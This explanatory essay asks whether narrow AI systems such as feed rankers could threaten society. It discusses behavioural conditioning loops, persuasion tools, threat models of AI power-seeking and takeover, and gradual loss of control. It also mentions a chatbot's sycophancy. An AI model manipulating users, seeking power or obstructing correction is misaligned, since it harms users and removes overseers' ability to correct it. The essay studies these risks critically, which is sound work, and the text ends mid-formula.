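# Whether narrow deep-learning systems can threaten society without general intelligence

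## The claim and the terms it uses

Warnings about catastrophe from artificial intelligence usually concern general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform most of the mental tasks a person can, across unrelated fields. Some people argue that narrow systems alone could seriously harm a society. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as ranking posts or choosing advertisements, and cannot transfer its skill to unrelated tasks. Jonathan Tennenbaum, a science writer with a doctorate in mathematics, argued in a 2023 article for Asia Times that AI would not have to be near general intelligence, or even resemble it, to be a major threat to society. He is concerned about conditioning, in which software would learn to change what people do by controlling the rewards and penalties that follow, and would do this to so many people at once that it was in effect running the society.

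Tennenbaum was responding to an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and AI researchers, asked laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Tennenbaum compared general AI to the hydrogen bomb, which a committee of leading physicists advised the United States in 1949 not to build, and then turned to the less spectacular systems already in use.

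### Narrow systems and how they learn

"Not general" can describe both narrow AI and general-purpose AI that falls short of artificial general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, performs a variety of tasks. Artificial general intelligence would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Tennenbaum's wording covers every system short of that, and some of the article's examples, such as GPT-4, are not narrow. The claim about narrow systems is therefore stricter and harder to defend than Tennenbaum's. It would also matter more if true, because narrow systems have determined what people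 see for many years.

Most of the systems in question use deep learning. An engineer sets up a network of simple processing nodes in many layers, and each connection between nodes has a numerical weight that sets its strength. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, scores its output, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Programmers don't write the rules the network follows. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

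The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. A recommender system, for example, is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. For every post it could show, a network uses numbers describing the post and the user's past behaviour to predict, say, a 0.04 probability that the user will click. The posts with the highest predictions go to the top of the feed. After the user clicks or scrolls past, training adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. Companies choose what to predict, and they have mostly chosen measures of engagement such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. The procedure doesn't account for whether a post is true or whether the user is glad to have seen it unless someone adds a measure of that to the objective.

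Reinforcement learning goes a step further. The system learns by trial and feedback which actions earn the most reward over time. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, training aims at the largest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only the next click matters. With γ close to 1, an item that earns nothing today can still be the best choice if it makes tomorrow's clicks likelier, and one way to make tomorrow's clicks likelier is to change the user. Much of the worry about narrow systems comes down to that last possibility.

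### Tennenbaum's argument

The Asia Times article is an essay and its premises are scattered, but they come to six.

1. Manipulating people does not take human-like intelligence. Quite primitive devices can do it, and Tennenbaum credits behaviourist psychologists with having established this long before AI. The premise is empirical, and it is about people as much as machines.
2. A deep-learning system optimises whatever objective it has. Tennenbaum describes the technology as optimisation algorithms, large computers and large data sets, and nothing else. This is true more or less by construction. Whether changing people is a good way to score on a particular objective is an empirical matter.
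3. Many AI systems already exist in order to change behaviour. Advertisers have put tens of billions into AI, teaching software adapts itself to draw better performance from each child, and chatbots coach people to stop smoking or work through depression. This is empirical too, and the easiest premise to check, though building a product to change behaviour is not the same as succeeding.
4. These systems reach whole populations, through the filtering and ranking of online media and through chatbots that companies can copy without limit. Again empirical.
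5. Organisations are joining AI systems into larger ones, until higher systems set the objectives of lower ones. Tennenbaum's word for the result is "supersystem". Here an observation about how firms and governments merge their data shades into a forecast.
6. Nobody can predict the result. GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, already had some 175 billion internal parameters that act together, so engineers cannot point to the one that needs correcting when the system misbehaves. For single systems the premise is empirical and well supported. For networks of systems it is an inference.

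From these Tennenbaum concludes that AI systems could take de facto control of a society, possibly with catastrophic consequences.

The six premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. They show that manipulation is possible and that the machinery for it is widespread, but they do not estimate how strongly that machinery affects people in ordinary life. A behaviourist in a laboratory controls nearly everything that happens to the subject during the experiment, whereas a news feed competes with the user's family, job, habits and other apps. If the effects of conditioning in ordinary life are weak or fade quickly, all six premises could be true and the conclusion false. The premise about objectives also leaves a gap, because a system that optimises watch time will learn to change its users only if changing them raises watch time more than simply guessing their tastes does, and only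 if its training can detect the difference.

Tennenbaum describes two scenarios. In the simpler one, a government deliberately places a network of behaviour-modifying AI systems in the media, the schools and elsewhere to "optimize" society. This works for a while, but then the government loses control of the network and society falls into chaos. In the other scenario, nobody intends this. Systems with enough access to the population learn to modify behaviour as a by-product of their training, and they gradually gain control as they become more connected. Tennenbaum stresses that they have no "will" or "desire" to take over. The deliberate scenario assumes only that the conditioning works, because a government that wants obedience supplies the objective itself. The unintended one also assumes that an ordinary commercial objective would reward changing people, which is much less obvious.

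Tennenbaum also believes that general AI is impossible in principle on digital computers, citing the complexity of living neurons and Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal systems, which Tennenbaum applies to every digital computer. This belief explains why Tennenbaum looked for danger elsewhere, but none of the six premises depends on it, so someone who thinks general AI is imminent can accept them all. Tennenbaum thinks restricting AI development itself would be harmful, and asks instead for regulation and human supervision of AI's spread, especially where systems merge.

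### Chollet's loop and the replies to it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, had made a sharper version of the case five years earlier. In March 2018, when Facebook was in trouble because the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users, Chollet argued in a long Twitter thread that privacy was the lesser worry. Elloi (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, copied the thread to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of the internet.

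Chollet observed that Facebook could measure a great deal about its users and also controlled what they saw. Anyone with both perception and action can run a loop, observing users, adjusting what they see, and repeating until the wanted opinions and behaviour appear. Reinforcement learning is the part of AI research that makes such loops efficient. Chollet wrote that political control of a population by this route "does not necessarily require very advanced AI".

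In *What worries me about AI*, an essay from later the same month, Chollet described how the loop could change a user's opinion. Suppose a user posts a view that the system's operator dislikes. The system shows the post only to people who hold the opposite view, and they attack it. After enough rounds, the user posts the view less often and perhaps believes it less. If the operator likes the view, the system shows the post to people who will applaud it. This is operant conditioning, in which rewards and penalties change how often a behaviour occurs. Here, other users deliver them without knowing it. Chollet also listed subtler methods, such as showing a view alongside things the user already identifies with, or picking the argument that has worked on people with a similar profile.

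In the essay, unlike in the thread, Chollet limited the claim. He thought that a product is a serious threat only if it meets most of four conditions: it both shows information and senses the user's reactions; typical users spend several hours a day on it; it has a social side, so that approval and disapproval can influence users; and its owner profits from manipulating users and keeping them on the product. Amazon's product recommendations do not meet the second condition. Social networks, in Chollet's view, combine the risk factors.

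According to Chollet, all this was possible in 2018 but had not happened because "we're really bad at AI". By this account, ad targeting across the industry used logistic regression until 2015, a simple statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability, and deep learning began to reach feeds and ad networks only around 2016. That fits poorly with the claim that the threat doesn't need very advanced AI, but it does yield a prediction. If weak techniques were the obstacle, the influence of feeds on their users should have grown as deep learning spread through them.

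The replies came within a day or so. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech companies* accepted that Facebook had manipulated users but denied that minds are so easy to change. People often fall for false stories, but their political loyalties are tied to identity and change very little. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the magazine that, by one estimate, seeing one more advertisement shifts the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. A 2017 study by economists found that polarization in the United States had risen fastest among the elderly, who use the internet least. Most people also get their news from several sources, so no single feed controls their whole picture of the world.

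These are good points against the idea that Facebook controlled its users' politics in 2018, but they are weaker objections to the loop. An estimate for one extra advertisement covers a single message that does not adapt to its viewer, while Chollet was describing years of exposure with constant correction. The evidence was also entirely about political belief, and a system could change how people spend their evenings without changing how they vote. However, Chollet gave only reasons to think that someone could run such a loop to completion on people, and had no experiment showing that anyone had done so.

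Other critics noted that Chollet worked at Google. Nautilus quoted his claim that essentially nothing about the threat applied to Google, Amazon or Apple, alongside computer scientist Fil Menczer's view that search engines also feed on people's biases. The Verge offered a simpler counterexample, saying that recommendations on YouTube, which Google owns, routinely pointed to extremist material without anyone intending it. Lialina (2018), in *Please show some conscience*, called the use of "AI" in such writing arbitrary and inconsistent. That complaint has some merit, since the thread uses "AI" for both logistic regression and systems that did not yet exist.

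A later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, contains the same two versions of the argument that Tennenbaum would give. In the first, a totalitarian government might take over a platform and use it to control opinion. In the second, feeds with no political goal were already doing damage, Chollet thought, because they maximise engagement and false news can be more outrageous than true news.

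### Persuasion tools and behaviour modification

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, moved the attention from platforms to whoever gets hold of the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, published the post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI catastrophe takes place, and labelled it speculation. It describes six tools:

- analyzers, which test and target propaganda;
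- feeders, which choose the news people get;
- chatbots that someone has retrained to persuade;
- coaches, which advise a human persuader during a conversation;
- drugs that make people suggestible;
- inputs crafted to make a target agree to something, which Kokotajlo expected to work on AI systems and presumably not on humans.

Several persuasion tools already existed in weak form. Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that it can get much better without general intelligence. Kokotajlo expected progress mainly because the tools improve along with big data and AI, which were both advancing rapidly. Faster feedback is another reason. Past propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signs of whether a message had worked, whereas software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, and language models make it easy to measure something as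 vague as a person's ideology. The tools don't have to be very good to matter. In the text on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Kokotajlo counts a 10 per cent improvement in how well a message spreads as a big deal. Movements would use such tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal, and the likely result is a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

Kokotajlo thought that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective ability to work out what is true would deteriorate, but not massively. Kokotajlo gave only a 5 per cent chance that the problem matters more than aligning AI systems with human goals. The post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggested a much larger threat. When a reader pointed out that the effects described would ordinarily count as people gaining power over other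 people, Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle had been a mistake, but still thought that an ideology that entrenches itself with AI tools is, in a sense, a strange kind of AI takeover.

A series of posts on the same forum in 2022 made a stronger claim. Its writer, who had worked for both social media companies and search engines, argued that narrow AI used to modify behaviour would be the chief danger to civilisation over the following ten years, because modifying behaviour had replaced production as the main business of the largest technology companies. Governments would use it to suppress dissent or stir up hatred of rivals, and feeds would go on promoting the most divisive issues. The harm in this account is to social cohesion, and it reinforces itself because developers who feel no solidarity with their users settle for metrics that are easy to measure.

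The series offers little evidence for such large claims, but its contrast between two kinds of company is more useful. According to this insider, social media companies tune their products to keep people on the site, while search engines count it as a success when someone clicks a result quickly and does not come back. The technology is similar, but the objectives differ. The writer also says that feed-ranking software made of hand-written rules, with no neural network, can still belong with the narrow AI systems to worry about, because the company keeps whichever version of the rules does best on its chosen metric. On this view, that selection matters more than deep learning, which makes the search for better versions faster and finer.

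### What would count as evidence

The industry calls the comparison of versions just described an A/B test. It is a randomised experiment: the experimenter assigns people by chance to two conditions, so that on average the groups differ only in what the experimenter changed. Without chance assignment, it is hard to learn how feeds affect people. If heavy users are unhappier than light users, the feed may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may scroll more. A field experiment is a randomised experiment on people using a real service in ordinary life, so its results are much easier to generalise to a whole population than those of a laboratory study.

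Researchers measure outcomes on all sorts of scales, and to compare them they express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale:

effect = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

Suppose people rate their warmth toward the opposing political party from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 20. If a feed lowers the average by 2 points, its effect is 0.1 SD. Someone at the median would drop to about the 46th percentile of the original ratings, a change that they and their friends probably wouldn't notice. An effect of 0.5 SD would take the same person down to about the 31st.

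### Grades of social threat

"Major threat to society" also needs a definition, because the writers above do not all mean the same thing by it. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) offers a starting point. Its basic term is the AI incident, which, in the wording quoted by the research blog beSpacific, includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Its most serious category, as the British trade association techUK reports it, is the AI disaster, which disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

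Those definitions suit sudden events better than slow ones. The literature on loss of control is more helpful for slow ones, though most of it concerns general-purpose systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes it, a "deviation" is low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can still interrupt it, and a "strict" one is severe and persistent. Bengio and colleagues add passive loss of control, which is close to Tennenbaum's drift. In this case, people rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes without any system seizing it.

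Three grades of threat are enough for narrow systems that condition behaviour. The mildest is harm to many individuals, who lose sleep, money, health or time they would rather have kept, while institutions keep working. The second is damage to institutions, when elections, news media, schools or health services work noticeably worse because AI systems have changed how people behave. The most serious is loss of control over a society, when its members can no longer correct or switch off the systems that shape their behaviour.

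Kokotajlo's forecast and most of the 2022 series belong in the middle grade. Tennenbaum's conclusion belongs in the gravest because the threat it describes would persist. Tennenbaum recalls the astronaut in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, who survives by shutting down the ship's computer, and asks whether he would have done so if the computer had first conditioned him not to.

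## Which dangers need general ability and which do not

When people call an AI system "more powerful", they can mean at least four things. It may have a wider range of skills, be stronger at one of them, be better at planning and acting without help, or have more reach into the world because more people use it or it controls more machinery. Harm can grow with any of the four, but "generality" refers only to the range of skills.

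### Breadth, strength, planning and reach

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI agents for generality, for autonomy, for the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and for "efficacy", which is roughly what this section calls reach. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A simulated board game matters least and the physical world most. In between is the "mediated" environment, where a system affects the world only through people who act on its output. Higher numbers mean more of each property:

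| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot that can operate a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car has a narrower range of skills than either chatbot, but unlike them, it can kill someone directly. It is dangerous because it can plan and act in the physical world.

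These scales leave out strength in a single skill. AlphaGo beat the best human players and hurt nobody, because winning at Go gives no power over anything else. The same strength at finding flaws in banking software would be dangerous. A system's reach can also grow without any change to its software. A ranking model that can do little damage in a trial with a thousand users can do a great deal with a billion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that an agent's efficacy jumps when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

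General systems can also spread faults from one field to another. If hospitals, banks and courts all use one language model, a flaw in the model affects all of them. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised agents may cause serious trouble in their own domain but are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. A feed ranker fits that rule badly. It has only one skill, so it would score 1 for generality, but it ranks posts about politics, medicine, money and everything else, so its effects can reach many sectors.

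Researchers don't agree on how finely to divide generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an older two-way split, in which systems are either narrow or general, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's graded scale. The two-way split is good enough for feed rankers and Go programs but works less well for systems like self-driving cars, which handle several related tasks.

### Why the worst outcomes may need more than a narrow system

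Physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), in its 2025 version, places the greatest risk where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence meet, a combination that only humans have had so far. Aguirre counts newsfeed algorithms as narrow AI and thinks that narrow AI, like ordinary software, can produce surprising results but only within a predictable range of behaviour. A chess program may find a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. This limit is less reassuring for a feed ranker, which only produces ordered lists of posts, because it is harder to predict what a billion people will do after reading them.

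The most careful statement of what a system would need in order to take power from humanity comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith sets three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion are examples.
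- **Agentic planning.** The system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world to work out where its actions would lead.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could judge, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

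Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands this has a reason to acquire power even if nobody gave it that aim. It also has a reason to deceive or obstruct anyone who might correct it.

An ordinary feed ranker doesn't plan or have strategic awareness. It sorts posts by predicted clicks and never compares courses of action. Carlsmith lists predicting human responses among the tasks that don't seem to require either ability, at least at the level of performance AI systems had reached when he wrote.

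Whether a ranker trained by reinforcement learning on months of rewards plans is harder to judge, because training favours posts that affect what the user does later. Carlsmith leaves a similar question open about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar carries out long and flexible strategies, but it is unclear whether it represents their distant consequences or has just learned moves that tend to work. Even if such a ranker does plan, it lacks strategic awareness. Its model of the world covers only users and posts, much as AlphaGo plans with a model that covers only the Go board. The ranker's model doesn't include engineers, servers or an off switch, so the ranker cannot plan around them.

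Carlsmith thinks systems that don't meet these conditions, and so don't seek power, may do a lot of harm, but only as much as the power they already have allows. They also won't fight to keep that power when people step in. Carlsmith compares them to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. It is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity's whole future. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070, about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later, covers only systems that meet all three conditions.

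This reasoning assumes that people will step in, which is its weak point for systems that condition behaviour. Unlike contamination, a product that shapes what its users want could weaken their wish to correct it, without any plan on the product's part. The harm could also build up too slowly to cause alarm. The company that profits from the product would then resist correction through lobbyists, lawyers and engineers who keep the service running. Still, these are familiar human obstacles. The tobacco industry put up the same ones for decades, and governments restricted smoking anyway. Carlsmith's argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that a narrow system's harm can last a long time, but the system itself does not act to make it permanent.

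Carlsmith warns that a specialised system without general intelligence could still be very dangerous if it were skilled at, say, hacking into computers and copying itself, or at swinging elections. But Carlsmith does think specialisation helps reduce the danger. A system good at one kind of science but poor at hacking, persuasion and strategy would be much less dangerous than an all-rounder, and about as useful for curing cancer.

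However, these dangerous specialists would still have strategic awareness. They would excel at a narrow range of tasks but have a broad understanding that no feed ranker has. Carlsmith's conditions cover many systems short of artificial general intelligence, but not strictly narrow ones.

### Unstoppable effects without general intelligence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define "prepotent" AI technology by its effects instead of its abilities. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should end. The definition does not require general intelligence, planning or goals. Critch and Krueger chose the concept partly to avoid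 assuming that a dangerous system must resemble a rational agent.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" lists three capabilities that might make a system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, which a narrow system could not have because it means outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers at independent research.

Fast replication is a stronger candidate for a danger that doesn't need general ability. A system might copy itself and use up physical resources faster than civilisation could respond. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, and it only has to solve a problem in one domain, getting past the immune system. The comparison shows that unstoppable harm doesn't require general ability, but not that a narrow AI system could cause it.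 A virus finds its raw materials inside the host, whereas software needs chips, electricity and maintenance, which people provide. A self-copying program would need many different skills to secure those for itself. Perhaps the most plausible narrow candidate is a biology model that helps someone create an organism that spreads on its own, though the unstoppable part would then be the organism rather than the model.

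The third capability, social acumen, is closest to conditioning. Critch and Krueger imagine a system that manipulates nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. They point out that one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust.

A feed ranker fails this test because the definition asks about a case where everyone suddenly agrees to get rid of the system. If the ranker influences people only through what they have come to want, it loses that influence once they all want it gone. They could then close the app and turn off the data centre. Influence could make a system prepotent only as a step towards something else, such as control of weapons or power grids, that would keep working after everyone had changed their minds.

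In reality, populations don't suddenly agree to stop a system, so one that they could stop may go on for decades. Critch and Krueger's definition excludes this possibility, but it is the one that worries Tennenbaum. The definition is therefore too strict to settle whether a society could lose control of narrow systems. It does establish that such a loss would lie in people's wishes and their failure to coordinate, and would be reversible in principle.

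Critch and Krueger's concept of prepotent AI is wider than it first seems. They count a technology already in use as newly deployed when it becomes prepotent, so the concept includes systems that could become unstoppable after deployment as people grow more dependent on them. They also count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, whether or not the decision-makers cooperate. A network of narrow systems could therefore be prepotent even if no member was, which makes Tennenbaum's idea of a supersystem more precise.

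*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how general capability could come from a collection of narrow and broad AI services, including services that develop new ones, with no single general agent in charge. Drexler mostly thinks this is safer than building one all-purpose agent. But the collection as a whole would have general ability, so it cannot show that narrow systems are enough to threaten society. Critch and Krueger thought that the AI of 2020 was too limited, in both its capabilities and its uses, to threaten human survival.

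### When people supply the missing ability

All of this concerns what the machine can do by itself. If a human user supplies the planning, strategic awareness and intent, the system only needs to be very good at one thing.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, people set out to do harm, and the system may work as designed. In misalignment, the system pursues something that nobody intended. Systemic risks arise when AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems, with effects that no single actor chose. Tennenbaum's government scenario is misuse, and the unintended scenario combines misalignment and systemic risk.

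Narrow AI differs from most weapons in that a copy costs almost nothing, and it can give its user a skill that no human has. The objection that any tool becomes a general agent if you count the person using it, so we learn nothing new about AI, is partly right. Dependence on a person also limits the danger, because a person can direct only so many systems at once, needs money and accomplices, and can be arrested. Four fields where the harm does not depend on influencing anyone's opinions show how the work is divided between person and machine.

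Specialised biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences. In September 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that such models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The scientists chose the purpose, selected the designs and did the laboratory work, while the models contributed one ability the scientists lacked.

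*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses biology as its leading example. It argues that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with strong biological capabilities. The expertise matters because a narrow model does little for someone without the training to use its output, while a general chatbot that can explain and troubleshoot may do more. The experiment shows that narrow models can design working viruses, but it is not a case of harm.

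**Automated trading.** On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to American regulators, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' software bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. People had set the goal, which was only to hedge an investment, and no one planned a crash. British trader Navinder Sarao later admitted to placing fake orders that day, so ordinary market manipulation also played a part.

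The 2010 flash crash is good evidence that narrow systems can do harm together that none of them would do alone. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because the selling program followed simple hand-written rules. The systems traded too fast for people to supervise, but they had no way to resist being stopped, and the futures market began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

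In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used with a central data platform. The platform combined records from checkpoints, cameras and personal files and flagged people for investigation. Officials decided what counted as suspicious and what to do about it, and they sent some of the people flagged to political education camps. Many of the checks visible in the app were simple rules, such as flagging anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. The repression depended much more on the number of police officers and the breadth of the data than on the sophistication of the software, so the case shows that even simple software can support widespread repression.

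In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of these identifications was wrong. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts check against other sources.

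If the officers' account is right, commanders supplied the intent and planning, and set the acceptable error rate and number of civilian deaths. The system produced a list longer than people could have compiled or properly checked. People still approved the names, but at 20 seconds each they could hardly have caught many mistakes.

Arresting or deterring the user is an obvious answer to misuse, but it fails when the user is the state. Surveillance is therefore the clearest way for narrow systems to contribute to the most serious grade of threat, in which a society can no longer correct what controls it. A government would still be in control, and the surveillance system would make that government much harder to remove. Police states achieved this kind of control with paper files and informers, so even narrow AI isn't necessary for it, though narrow AI makes it cheaper and reduces the number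 of willing people it needs.

### What recent writers say, and what they leave unexamined

Transformer argues that the focus on artificial general intelligence leads people who think it is far off to dismiss nearer dangers. The article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It acknowledges that some risks, "such as loss of control", do depend on general intelligence.

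Its examples do not clearly distinguish narrow capabilities from narrow systems. One example is GPT-4o, a chatbot so sycophantic that it may have contributed to several suicides. But GPT-4o is a general-purpose model with one harmful trait. Evidence that a broad system has a dangerous narrow capability is only weak evidence about narrow systems.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises governments to watch for particular abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, rather than for a vague threshold of general intelligence. A system can threaten national security even if it cannot do ordinary tasks such as folding clothes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says a system may not need to act as an agent to achieve superhuman performance, but expects the largest effects on society to come from fully autonomous agents that combine superhuman abilities.

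Transformer's concession about loss of control is broader than Carlsmith's conditions justify, since those stop well short of general intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and argue that limited systems can create difficult control problems when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They picture the problem as a gap:

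G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can bring about at time t, and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only an aid to thought, and a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate. The gap can widen even when a narrow system's software stays the same, if the people who once did its work retire and no one else learns how.

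Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard for claims about the final outcome. They argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that handing decisions to machines doesn't establish a permanent loss of control while people can still overrule or replace the machines. None of the four cases above comes close to meeting that standard.

Whether dangerous narrow systems would arrive before general ones is now mostly a historical question, because the strongest public models as of December 2026 are general. A general model can also operate narrow tools. *Keep the Future Human* describes systems in which one network does the core reasoning and others perform narrower tasks. In such a system, a general model might do the planning that a human expert did in the biology experiment, and testing the general and narrow models separately could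 miss what they can do together.

Attention has shifted to general models, and so has some regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rule that does not apply to feed-ranking systems or specialised biology models. The act does cover narrow systems in risky uses such as policing, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems. Military targeting is a clearer gap, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

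## How an algorithm can learn to condition human choices

Tennenbaum's first premise is that manipulating people does not require human-like intelligence. Behaviourist psychologists gathered much of their evidence on conditioning from pigeons and rats, and designed the rewards themselves. More recently, researchers have used algorithms to design the rewards and tested the results on people, most often by steering them towards one of two buttons.

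### Reinforcement, extinction and intermittent reward

*The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes the standard experiment in operant conditioning. A hungry pigeon stands in a closed box, facing a plastic disc. When it pecks the disc, a tray of grain comes within reach for about four seconds. Even one such reward makes the pigeon peck more often, which psychologists call reinforcement. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, pecking falls back to its original rate or below, which they call extinction. Skinner measured only the rate of pecking, so the theory doesn't need to explain what the bird thinks.

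Few actions in daily life pay off every time. Skinner began studying what happens when they don't because, around 1930, he was running out of food pellets on a Saturday afternoon. To save pellets, he rewarded his rats only for the first lever press after each minute had passed, and to his amazement they pressed more. The rule that decides when a behaviour earns a reward is a reward schedule. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, catalogued such rules using about 70,000 hours of recordings and a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons. Four basic types recur:

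| Reward schedule | What earns the reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause after each reward, then faster and faster responding |
| Variable interval | The first response after an unpredictable time | A steady rate |
| Fixed ratio | Every nth response, as in piecework pay | A high rate, with short pauses after each reward |
| Variable ratio | A response after an unpredictable number of others, as in gambling | A very high rate, even at a net loss |

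Intermittent reward also makes behaviour last longer once the rewards stop. One pigeon in Skinner's article eventually had to peck 900 times for each helping of grain. After the experimenters disconnected the tray, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. Skinner still saw traces of variable-ratio training in some animals six years later.

Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and they disagree about its cause. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an explanation based on the number of missed rewards rather than the number of responses. A bird that has received grain for every peck misses a reward on its next peck once the grain stops, but the pigeon on the 900-peck schedule missed only about 81 rewards in its 73,000 pecks. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes another explanation, in which the end of rewards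 is hard to detect after patchy rewards because it looks much like what came before. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two older theories, one that the animal has learned to keep going while frustrated and the other that it has learned that a run of failures tends to end in a reward. Whichever is right, the way to sustain a behaviour is to reward it often at first, then less often and unpredictably.

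One of Skinner's experiments already used a simple version of Chollet's loop of observing and adjusting. A pigeon got grain for a peck only if it had waited at least three minutes since its last peck. This schedule was unstable because a hungry bird pecked too soon, got less grain and became hungrier, while a well-fed bird got more grain until it was full. The experimenters kept a pigeon responding day and night for about two months by changing the required wait whenever the rate at which it got grain drifted. They needed no other information to make the adjustments.

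### The learning rule and the choice rule

A short formula captures much of this. Let V be the value a learner places on an option, and let r be what the option has just paid, with 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing. After each choice, the learner updates the value of the option it chose:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. The term r − V is the surprise, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise added to the old V.

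A second formula, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. For options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

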